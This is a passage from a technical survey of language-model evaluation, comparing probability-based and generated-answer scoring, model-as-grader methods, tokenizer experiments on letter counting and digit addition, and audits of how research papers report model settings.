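Wang and colleagues always had the model write its most probable token, so random sampling could not have caused the mismatches. In evaluations that sample the reply, sampling is another source of disagreement. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of how models choose pronouns, shows this mathematically. If the most probable answer has a probability of 60%, a single sample will differ from it 40% of the time.

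Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, made a similar comparison with ten models, including base models, on three benchmarks. On MMLU, label scoring agreed with the written answer on 25% of questions for LLaMA-1 7B and on 84.5% for the chat version of Llama 2 70B. The larger model's accuracy differed by only 1.1 points between the two methods, even though its answers differed on 15.5% of questions.

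The two studies report very different results for label scoring on the Llama 2 chat models. Lyu and colleagues ended the prompt with "The correct answer is", so that a letter was a natural next token. Wang and colleagues used no such lead-in and took the letter probabilities at the start of the reply. The MMLU scores, in percent:

| Model | Written answer, study with lead-in | Label scoring, with lead-in | Written answer, study without lead-in | Label scoring, without lead-in |
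|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.0 | 41.3 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 47.0 | 48.5 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.5 | 56.6 | 55.6 | 53.9 |

The scores for written answers differ by at most one point between the studies, while the label scores differ by up to 8.3 points. The lead-in is the most likely explanation, though other differences between the prompts may have contributed. Evaluators can therefore avoid much of the mismatch that Wang and colleagues found by making sure that the model is about to write a letter. Even then, Lyu and colleagues found that the two methods gave different answers on 19% of questions for Llama 2 7B.

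Answer-string scoring gave nine of the ten models in Lyu and colleagues' study a higher MMLU score than their written answers did. But on TruthfulQA, it lowered the score of the Llama 2 7B chat model from 60.5% to 27.0%. The wrong options in TruthfulQA are often popular misconceptions, and a sentence that people often repeat may have a high probability even when it is false.

### The case for each method

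Besides working for base models, probability-based scoring takes little compute. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) explains that generating a reply takes one step per token, whereas scoring takes only one run of the model per option. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a new test of higher-level mathematics, uses this approach because it avoids extraction failures and gives the same result every time.

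The mathematics test's developers also argue that comparing probabilities reduces the influence of the order of the options. Evidence from chat models suggests the opposite. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) shuffled the options repeatedly and used entropy to measure how much the answers varied. Entropy is 0 if the answer never changes. For Google's Gemma 7B, it was 0.87 bits with label scoring and 0.56 with written answers. For Mistral 7B, which usually began its reply with the letter of its answer, both methods gave 0.52.

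Gemma usually began its reply by repeating "Answer:", so the first token was usually not an answer letter. Its MMLU score was 30.2% with label scoring and 50.8% with written answers. Using the probabilities at the third token, where the letter normally appeared, made Gemma's answers slightly more stable, but the written answers were still better.

Neither method is always more stable, and some evidence favors probabilities. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B that it was a person of a certain sex, ethnicity or migration status and gave it MMLU questions. The average standard deviation of its scores was 1.3 points when they compared the probabilities of the four possible replies and 2.0 points when the model wrote its answer. They made this comparison on only one small model, and the written answers included a little random sampling,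 which may account for part of the difference.

The main weakness of label scoring is that it hides refusals and other replies outside the options, which can make a weak model look more useful than it is. In experiments with capable chat models, label scoring more often underestimates what the model can do.

Answer-string scoring is also difficult because a correct answer can be written in many ways. For the silicon question, the model may divide its probability among "oxide", "silicon dioxide" and "silica", though only one of them is listed. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, point out that raw log-probabilities also depend on how common the words are. They add that models still often do worse on language tasks when asked directly than when scored by log-probabilities, probably because they also have to understand the instructions.

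Generated answers are closer to how people use a model and let it reason before answering, but the evaluator has to find the answer in the reply. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby et al., September 2026) reports results for eight open models on RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The table gives the log-probability score and three scores for a single set of generated replies. "Exact" accepts only a reply that matches the answer key completely, "prefix" accepts a reply that begins with the correct letter, and "pattern" searches the reply for the chosen option.

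| Model | Log-probability | Exact | Prefix | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 86.6 | 2.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 59.2 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |
| Primus-Nemotron 70B | 84.1 | 84.2 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| Primus-Merged 8B | 73.8 | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| Foundation-Sec 8B | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 78.2 |
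| RedSage-Qwen3 8B | 84.2 | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 |

For most models, the log-probability score and the pattern score are close, with a median gap of 2.8 points. But Gemma-4 loses 41 points when it writes its answers, and Qwen3.6 gains 27. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, which log-probability scoring doesn't allow, and that may explain its gain. But on a second benchmark with only 100 questions, Qwen3.6 scored 80% with log-probabilities and 57% with written answers, so an evaluator can't measure a model's gap once and correct all its scores by that amount.

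GPT-OSS scored close to the guessing rate on RedSage-Bench with both log-probability scoring and generated answers, but it got 86% on another multiple-choice cybersecurity test in the same study. Both setups most likely failed on RedSage-Bench, so agreement between the two methods is not enough reason to trust their results.

### How much prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring

If scoring rules miss correct answers that a model words differently, some of the variation between prompts comes from the rules rather than the model. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on each of six benchmarks. They scored the results conventionally, using log-likelihoods for multiple-choice questions and fixed rules for written answers. They also had Google's Gemini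 2.0 Flash compare each written reply with the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper gives the corresponding range as 17 points, which is impossible because 12 scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.4 points. The range was probably 1.7 points.

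Hua and colleagues also calculated how similarly any two templates ranked the models. A rank correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Each row compares the same models under both methods:

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
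| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

This is strong evidence that a poor match between template and scoring method can create large differences. Five of the 12 multiple-choice templates ask for a reply that begins with words other than the option, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". An evaluator who scores the options directly after such a prompt is scoring them at a point where the template asks for different words. Few evaluators would do this on purpose, so the 65-point range is weak evidence about benchmarks whose templates were designed for label scoring.

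The multiple-choice comparison also changes both whether the model writes a reply and how its answer is graded. The judge graded written replies, while the conventional method used none. A simple pattern search on the same replies might have worked as well as the judge. The MATH results suggest this, because the conventional method there was a careful program that recognizes equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's.

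The judge does not remove all sensitivity either. On GPQA, the four open models still had a rank correlation of only 0.50. Hua and colleagues report 0.90 when they include three commercial models, but those are probably so much stronger than the open ones that their ranks rarely change.

Results for single questions show the effect of the template more clearly than average scores, in which the changes largely cancel out. Human annotators checked the replies to 50 questions per benchmark, each under all 12 templates. Gemma 2 was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of the GPQA questions, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge and 73% across all six benchmarks. Since the model always wrote its most probable token, the differences between its replies to the same question must have come from the template.

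Hua and colleagues are therefore right that rigid scoring greatly exaggerates how much average scores depend on the prompt. The effect also appears in an older model, Llama 2 7B, for which the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised the average from 37% to 56%. But a model can still give different answers to the same question under different templates, which matters to anyone who relies on a single answer.

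### Grading by a second model

A model that grades replies normally receives the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches the correct answer. This is easier than answering the question, and it works for wordings that no rule anticipated. In cybersecurity, for example, Berriche and colleagues' grading model accepts "Fancy Bear" when the correct answer is "APT28", because both names refer to the same group of hackers.

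Biderman and colleagues point out that this approach is circular, because the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models that researchers want to test. Evaluators therefore have to check the grader against people. In the study by Hua and colleagues, the grader's agreement with the human majority was 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, which asks for short answers about stories, but the human annotators also agreed less with each other there, at 0.69 on a related scale.

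The choice of grader can affect the result. Hua and colleagues regraded the ARC-Challenge replies with GPT-4o mini, and most models' average scores changed by 0.1 points or less. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which averaged 95.1% when it graded its own replies and 95.9% when GPT-4o mini graded them. Its standard deviation across templates fell from 2.0 points to 0.5, so most of its apparent sensitivity to the prompt came from the grading.

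A general-purpose model may also grade poorly without examples or training. Wang and colleagues tested several ways of extracting choices from replies to their survey questions. String matching was right 55% of the time. Mistral 7B was right 35% of the time without examples and 72% with four. After training on 80 labelled replies, the same model reached 96%, and with 1,000 it reached 99%. People had to label those replies, but that took far less work than reading every reply in a benchmark.

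Evaluators who use a model as grader don't need multiple-choice options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) tests models on free-form questions and has another model compare each reply with a reference answer. This changed the ranking of models considerably. Benchmarks that looked almost solved in multiple-choice form showed much more room for improvement, because models could no longer guess or eliminate options. On GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the evaluation cost no more than multiple choice, even with the large model DeepSeek-V3 as grader.

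### What evaluators use in 2026

Evaluators still use all these methods in 2026, and the choice depends mostly on the model. Probability-based scoring remains common for base models and small open models. Berriche and colleagues could not use it for GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the services they used don't provide the necessary probabilities. For such models, evaluators grade the written reply with a pattern search, a specialized program such as Math-Verify, or another model.

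Berriche and colleagues chose a language model as the grader for their own harness after checking that none of the eight benchmarks they studied was meant to test whether a model follows an answer format. They fix the grading model, its prompt and its temperature (which controls how random its output is) so that the grader stays the same across evaluations. They also recommend storing the raw replies so that a team can correct grading errors without rerunning the tested model.

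## Experiments that change the tokenizer or the way text is split

All the models in the experiments so far read text through the tokenizer they were trained with. Researchers have also trained several models that differ only in their tokenizer, to find out whether a tokenizer makes a model worse at something. In other experiments, they split the same text in different ways for a trained model to see if the usual split hides something it can do.

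### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

Comparing Llama 3 with Qwen3 reveals little about their tokenizers, because the two models also differ in architecture, training text and length of training. For TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models, each with an existing tokenizer such as GPT-2's or GPT-4o's. All 14 have the same architecture, with about one billion parameters excluding the token vectors, and were trained on the same mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. Tokens that appear in several tokenizers also started with the same vector in each of those models.

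Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, but the amount of text this covers depends on the tokenizer. It is about 100 GB with ByT5's tokenizer, which uses single bytes, and 471 GB with Gemma 2's. If every model had trained on the same text instead, the ByT5 model would have needed almost five times as many training steps as the Gemma 2 model. Altıntaş and colleagues checked their choice by training four models on equal amounts of text. The amount of text affected scores on ordinary questions, but it didn't explain how much scores dropped on altered ones.

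The benchmark has about 5,000 questions. Its main part starts from 40 easy questions that most of the models get right, such as completing "The capital of France is". Native speakers translated these and then altered them in realistic ways, such as typing Turkish on an English keyboard or misplacing a space. The benchmark also includes 20 arithmetic and 44 science questions with their own alterations. The models were scored with answer-string scoring, corrected for length in bytes. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model lost, as a percentage, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a loss of 25%.

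| Change | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styled Unicode characters, such as letters in circles | 53% | 11% (XGLM) | 61% (Comma, mBERT) |
| Optional accents and similar marks, not English | 44% | 33% (TokenMonster) | 55% (Llama 3.2) |
| Foreign keyboard or Latin spelling, not English | 31% | 23% (TokenMonster) | 36% (Qwen3) |
| Scientific notation and diagrams | 28% | 10% (TokenMonster) | 43% (Tekken) |
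| Formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language | 22% | 14% (mBERT) | 29% (XGLM) |
| Typos, scanning errors and stray spaces, English | 15% | 10% (TokenMonster) | 19% (Aya) |
| Different word forms, not English | 4% | −7% (TokenMonster) | 11% (BLOOM) |

Averaged over all changes, the loss ranged from 17% for TokenMonster to 27% for Mistral's Tekken, with the other 12 tokenizers between 22% and 26%. XGLM shares second place only because its tokenizer converts styled characters to ordinary ones before splitting the text. Without the styled-character column, it would be in the bottom half. The conversion also prevents a model with this tokenizer from writing styled characters.

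TokenMonster's lead is surprising because its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and comes only from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that consistency helps. Unlike most tokenizers, TokenMonster treats "hello" the same with or without a leading space. Its model also did worse on the unaltered questions, so its score had less room to fall.

Some of these losses have nothing to do with tokens, because a typo or a missing accent can make a question harder for any reader. Only the differences between models show the tokenizer's influence, and these are 33 points for scientific notation but 9 for English typos. All the questions are variants of about a hundred originals, so a gap of one or two points means little.

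Making the model larger didn't help much. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the average loss was 26% at 300 million parameters, 26% at one billion and 22% at seven billion. Token healing and exact byte probabilities, which repair a bad split at the end of a prompt, also helped little, probably because most of the alterations are in the middle of the text.

### Predicting which tokenizer will do better

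In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) looked for a measurable feature of tokenizers that makes models better. Evaluators could use such a feature to predict which models a benchmark puts at a disadvantage. They tested 159 models on 48 benchmarks in nine languages, using TokSuite and two other collections of models built to compare tokenizers.

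The choice of tokenizer clearly affected the TokSuite models' scores. The best and worst models' average scores differed by 3.4 to 8.0 points, depending on the language, and scores on one analogy benchmark ranged from 36% to 82%. Model size may explain part of these differences, because a larger vocabulary needs more embedding vectors. Counting those vectors, the models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters, although they were meant to be identical apart from the tokenizer.

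Lopardo and colleagues then tried 29 features, such as the average number of tokens per word. Nineteen correlated significantly with the scores, but the strongest, the number of tokens in the vocabulary that begin with a space, had a correlation of only 0.27, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in scores. Almost every feature was associated with higher scores on some benchmarks and lower scores on others. Once they took model size into account, no feature explained more than an additional 1.5% of the variation, and combining two features hardly helped. One feature they designed had a correlation of −0.85 with English scores in TokSuite, but they had expected a positive correlation, and the feature had no consistent relationship with scores in the models they had trained.

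*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) trained models of 1.27 billion parameters with 46 tokenizer configurations. Models predicted text better when their tokenizers used the vocabulary more evenly. Evenness had a correlation of −0.80 with bits per byte, a measure on which lower scores are better. But no feature predicted every outcome, which agrees with Lopardo and colleagues.

Meister also retrained five configurations, changing only the random seed. On a test of short Python programs, models next to each other in the ranking differed by less than the standard deviation between these reruns. TokSuite has only one model per tokenizer, so some of its smaller gaps may also be random.

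For models already in use, the evidence is only a correlation. In *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) tested four models on seven tasks and measured how badly the tokenizer split the words in each question. With their best measure, the questions a model got wrong had significantly worse splits in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and task. But tokenizers mostly split rare words, and questions with rare words may be harder anyway. Pawar and colleagues call tokenization a weak cause of errors.

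A tokenizer can therefore change a model's scores, but nobody can yet calculate the effect from the tokenizer alone.

### Giving a trained model unusual splits

A tokenizer's vocabulary usually allows many ways to split a text other than the one the tokenizer produces. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks using the tokenizer's normal split, a random split into smaller pieces, and one token per character. The text was identical in all three cases, so only the split could have changed the scores.

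| Model | Score kept, random split | Score kept, single characters | MMLU, normal | MMLU, random split | MMLU, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 71.7 | 68.0 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 68.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 59.5 | 43.2 | 30.4 |

The models never saw such splits in training, so it is remarkable that they can do this at all. But the share of the score kept overstates how much ability remains on multiple-choice tests, where guessing already gives about 25%. When text was split into single characters, OLMo 2 kept half of its MMLU score but fell from 34 points above guessing to 5.

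This ability depends on instruction tuning. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models a request split into single characters, the models replied with many non-words, such as "haviin". The base version of Llama 3.1 8B still recognized oddly split words, and repeated them correctly 91% of the time, almost the same rate as the instruction-tuned version. Neither version did much better than chance at telling an oddly split word from a misspelled one.

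Zheng and colleagues conclude that both models treat an odd split like bad spelling. The base model continues the text in the same style, while the instruction-tuned model has learned to reply in normal English however the request looks. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, they trained a small model on requests and replies with no chat template to separate the two, and it wrote nonsense when the request was oddly split.

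This suggests that a few odd tokens in a prompt will do little to lower the benchmark score of a capable chat model that writes out its answer, though base models are more at risk.

The unusual splits even improved some results. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks in which they expected the normal tokens to be a handicap, and tested Llama 3.1 8B on them. They used single characters for the first three tasks and regrouped the digits for the sums:

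| Task | Normal split | Changed split |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words whose first letters form an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the right description of a program | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

In these cases the normal split hid something the model could do. But splitting text into single characters doesn't always help, even with spelling. It lowered the same model's score from 68.0% to 52.7% on CUTE, an existing benchmark of how well models know and manipulate the letters in their tokens.

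### Differences between languages

English may be an easy case, because it dominates the text from which most vocabularies and models are built. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the experiment in 27 languages with six tests. The average loss, as a share of the original score, was:

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
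|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Qwen3 and Gemma 3 lost fairly little performance in English, Spanish and French, but much more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. Larger models were somewhat more robust. On a reading test, the loss from random splits was 14.6% for Qwen3 4B and 10.8% for Qwen3 14B.

Smaller pieces also make the input longer, which could explain the losses. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi reran a translated version of ARC with splits that had at most 5% more tokens than normal. Accuracy stayed almost the same in English (88.0% to 87.9%) but fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian. The average loss over the 24 languages they list was 2.8 points, so the position of the splits matters even when the length hardly changes. But these splits probably also keep more of the normal tokens, so the experiment doesn't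 fully separate the two causes.

A small loss doesn't always mean that a model handles single characters well, because its tokenizer may already split the text almost that finely. Qwen3's tokenizer does this with Telugu, and the model's Telugu score on the same test was 42.7% normally and 42.0% with single characters. Gemma 3, whose tokenizer has longer Telugu tokens, fell from 44.8% to 36.0%. Ghosh and Jyothi left Telugu and eight similar languages out of their main comparison for this reason.

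One of their results is an artifact of answer formatting. Random splits appeared to raise Qwen3 4B's score on the ARC questions by more than a quarter. But its score with normal tokenization was only 38%, compared with 78% for Qwen3 8B, because it often did not reply with a single letter as instructed. The increase is therefore not evidence of how the model handles tokens.

Ghosh and Jyothi also tried to make Qwen3 8B more robust by training it on English ARC questions, using 30 copies of each question, each split differently. The average score across languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with normal splits and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random splits. Most of this gain came from the extra training, because training on 30 copies with the normal split gave 81.2% and 73.7%. The relative loss from random splits stayed at about 9%.

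Random splits are artificial, but ordinary typing errors also break up words. In TokSuite, models lost 15% of their accuracy in English and 21% in the other languages when the text contained such errors. If the space in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("number of days") is one letter out of place, Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits the phrase into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", which have little to do with either word.

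These experiments don't show how much of a model's low score in a given language comes from its tokenizer. Languages that tokenizers split into many tokens often have less training text too, and Ghosh and Jyothi could not separate the two effects.

### Counting letters

If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", the model receives token numbers that don't show the letters, so it has to learn from its training text that "berry" has two r's. Early chatbots miscounted the r's in "strawberry", and people often cite this as proof that language models can't reason.

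Learning how its tokens are spelled helps a language model connect related words that have no token in common. For example, Zheng and colleagues point out that GPT-2's tokenizer has one token for " dictionary" but splits " dictionaries" into " diction" and "aries".

Tokens make exact counting harder, but they don't make it impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a short proof. The letters of a text are divided among its tokens, so the number of r's in the text is the sum of the numbers in its tokens:

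r's in "strawberry" = 1 in "str" + 0 in "aw" + 2 in "berry" = 3

Because a vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token and add them up.

Researchers can estimate how much the hidden letters matter by making them visible to an unchanged model. Single-character tokens raised Llama 3.1 8B's counting accuracy by 7 points. *See the Text* (2025) describes a similar test with Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small model that can also read images. The model correctly answered 58.0% of 5,000 counting questions given as text and 63.8% of the same questions given as pictures. Most of the errors remained in both experiments, so these small models also had trouble with the counting itself. However, the gains may understate the effect of hidden letters, since an unfamiliar kind of input can also reduce accuracy.

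In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 scored close to 33% on counting questions, the score expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models gave the same answer, usually "1", to nearly every question.

Newer open models do much better. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on spelling tasks, including counting all the letters in a word. With four solved examples, Qwen3.5 was right 69.8% of the time at 2 billion parameters, 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion.

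Their results also don't fully fit the idea that models miscount letters because tokens hide them. Without solved examples or reasoning, the models counted the letters of English words correctly 97.7% of the time when the word was a single token, even though such a token hides every letter. Accuracy fell to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. A typical mistake was to count 11 letters in "undeclared", which has 10 letters and which the tokenizer splits into "unde", "cl" and "ared".

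Larni and colleagues attribute this to the tokens, but words with more tokens are usually also longer, and counting to 15 is harder than counting to 5. Their comparison with random strings of letters is better evidence because the strings were as long as the English words but were split into shorter tokens, with 1.9 letters per token instead of 3.2. Across the benchmark's tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those 25. If the models had been relying on familiar words, the random strings should have been harder.

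Written reasoning doesn't always help. Given four solved examples, Qwen3.6 27B judged whether a string was a palindrome with 95.2% accuracy without reasoning and 88.6% with it.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading commercial models have answered the strawberry question correctly since at least late 2025. In November 2025, ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still gave wrong answers to slight variations, such as a misspelled "strawberry" or an invented word. The paper also gives evidence that developers had trained newer models on the famous question. If so, a correct answer to it is weak evidence that a model can count letters. But the variations were a few hand-picked examples, so they don't show how often the models failed, and the companies have released newer models since. SyntaxBench includes no commercial models, so neither source shows that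 the best models of late 2026 can't count letters.

### How digit grouping affects sums

Numbers have a similar problem. GPT-3's tokenizer had no consistent rule for them and might have a token for 710 but none for 711. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every number of up to three digits and cuts longer numbers into groups of three, starting from the left. People write commas from the right. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, showed what this does to a sum:

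| | Normal tokens | Tokens if the numbers have commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Answer | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

With commas, each group of digits in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it, apart from any carried 1. For example, 080 + 456 = 536. Without commas, the groups no longer line up. The first groups add up to 1182, or 1183 with the carried 1, but the answer's first token holds only "118". The 3 goes at the start of the next token, whose other two digits come from different groups.

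Singh and Strouse tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven- to nine-digit addition problems, with eight solved examples in each prompt. Adding commas to the numbers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

Commas helped mainly because they grouped digits from the right. Singh and Strouse tested two other explanations, that commas are common in training text and that they give the model more tokens to compute with. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well when they marked groups from the right, so the comma itself mattered little. Extra tokens alone didn't help, whether they were separators that marked groups from the left or spaces around the plus and equals signs.

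The errors also followed a regular pattern. When the answer had more digits than either number, as in the example, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time without commas. Apart from a few invalid replies, its wrong answers always had the first three digits right and the fourth, which starts the second token, wrong. When the answer was as long as one of the numbers, the model was right about 94% of the time without commas. The number of carries made no clear difference.

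Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in the same way. *IGC* (2025), a paper on adding a calculator to that model, explains that, for example, which token contains the thousands digit depends on the number's length. When Zheng and colleagues regrouped the digits for Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. They added no commas, so commas can't have caused the gain.

The evidence for grouping digits from the right comes mainly from tests of adding long numbers. Meister measured how closely each tokenizer's digit groups matched the groups that commas would mark. Models whose tokenizers matched more closely predicted program code better, but did not score significantly better on the Python test.

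Singh and Strouse also had GPT-3.5 repeat the addition problem with commas before solving it, and it did almost as well as when they supplied the commas. A current model that reasons in writing can do the same, and one that can run a program doesn't need to add the digits itself. The accuracy figures here are for models from 2023 and 2024 that answered directly, so they don't show that today's leading models have trouble with addition.

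### When the failure belongs to the deployed system

In March 2023, GPT-3.5 scored 75.6% on long sums written without commas and 97.8% when commas were added. The lower score was a fair measure of how the model would handle sums typed without commas, because users got the same default tokenization. But it was an artifact as a measure of whether the model could add, since adding commas raised the score so much.

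The same distinction applies to the other experiments. People type Turkish on English keyboards, so users of such models would experience the kind of losses measured in TokSuite. Users never encounter randomly split words, because the service runs the tokenizer for them. Llama 3.1's 24% loss from random splits would matter in practice only if somebody changed the tokenizer after training. Ghosh and Jyothi note that developers sometimes do this to save computation or to support another language.

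Models do some tasks badly on their own but can do them well with tools. Larni and colleagues asked models to copy the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best model got 6.75% right with four solved examples. A short program can do this without error, and Larni and colleagues recommend using one. The low score matters to a developer whose product has no access to such a program, but it is weak evidence about an agent that can write one.

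To test whether tokenization caused a failure, an evaluator can repeat the questions with commas in the numbers or spaces between the letters, and can let the model reason or use a program. A sharp rise in the score is evidence of an artifact. If the score stays low, the cause is still uncertain, because the unfamiliar format may have created new difficulties.

Spelling errors are a poor guide to a model's other abilities. Lopardo and colleagues compared the TokSuite models' results on spelling and text-manipulation tasks with their average on ordinary benchmarks. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only one of seven task groups showed a significant correlation, and that result came from a single Farsi test with 40 questions.

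## Audits of published papers and of models served over the internet

To find out how often published scores depend on details that readers never see, researchers have to examine papers and commercial services as they are. Controlled experiments can measure only how a change in setup affects a score.

### The *Frontier Lag* audit

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited how academic papers describe the models and settings behind their claims about AI. They searched OpenAlex, a public database of research papers, for language-model keywords and found 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026. Of these, 18,574 tested a named model on an applied task, often a medical one, and reported a numerical result.

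A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each paper's title and abstract, decided whether the paper qualified, and filled in a fixed list of fields, such as the model tested, the prompting strategy and the use of tools. It also read the full text of the 4,766 papers that had a machine-readable copy available. To check the inclusion decisions and the fields that require judgment, the two authors independently coded a sample, and a language model directed by one of them settled their disagreements, producing a reference set of 231 papers. Using coders from outside the project would have made the check more independent.

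The full texts often left out basic settings:

| Detail | Share of papers that report it, where it applies |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied to the model | 1.2% |

The last figure rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those from early 2026. None of the 705 education papers reported everything. Gringras and Salahshoor also report that 2.2% of abstracts mention the reasoning mode, but abstracts have little room for settings, so the 21.2% rate for full texts is more informative.

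Some of these omissions are probably harmless. Researchers who gave a model no tools may not think to say so, and one such omission excludes a paper from the 1.2%. Not reporting whether a model used reasoning is a bigger problem, because some models reason by default and others don't.

The audit's best-known finding is that papers tested outdated models. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, or about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

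The size of this gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Most papers don't give a date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay would make the median gap 14.84 points, and assuming a year would make it 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with an index score, the median was 3.52. Those papers may be more careful than the rest, so their median may not hold for the others, but it suggests that 10.45 could be much too high. Many papers also name the model only as "ChatGPT". The audit counted these as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and choosing the version by date instead lowered the median gap to 9.01.

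Testing an old model matters less if the paper limits its conclusions to that model, but Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general. In fields where they expected a comparison with humans, 8.9% of papers had three faults at once: a model at least 12 points behind, a gap in eliciting or reporting the model's abilities, and a general conclusion without a human comparison. With a looser definition of the third fault, the share was 36.8%.

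The audit found no good evidence that papers with negative conclusions tested especially outdated models. After adjustment for field, year and journal, these papers used models 0.29 points closer to the frontier than papers with positive conclusions did, and the confidence interval included zero.

To illustrate how the effects of settings can add up, Gringras and Salahshoor start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. They remove reasoning, tools and other help in nine steps and arrive at 9.9%. Six of the steps are estimates from loosely comparable results, and each of the three measured steps also replaces the model with an older one, so the total drop doesn't measure what poor settings do to one model.

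Gringras and Salahshoor checked which settings papers reported. They did not rerun any of the tests, so the audit doesn't show whether the scores were wrong, and an unreported setting may have been a sensible one. None of the eight settings they coded concerns the space before an answer, the chat template or answer extraction. Papers that omit whether reasoning was on probably omit these smaller details too, but Gringras and Salahshoor didn't count how many papers include them.

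### Missing prompts and extraction code

Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals. The audit found that 96.9% of the papers named the model version, but only 49.1% gave the prompt itself. A paper can name its prompting strategy, such as asking without solved examples, without printing the prompt. Only 15.1% of the papers explained how they handled randomness in the replies, and 6.3% said whether the model had web access.

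These papers appeared between late 2022 and mid-2024 in journals among the top tenth, so the rates for the wider literature may well be lower. The test date is the only item that both audits counted. Ko and colleagues found it in 50.9% of the papers they audited, compared with 18.4% in the broader sample.

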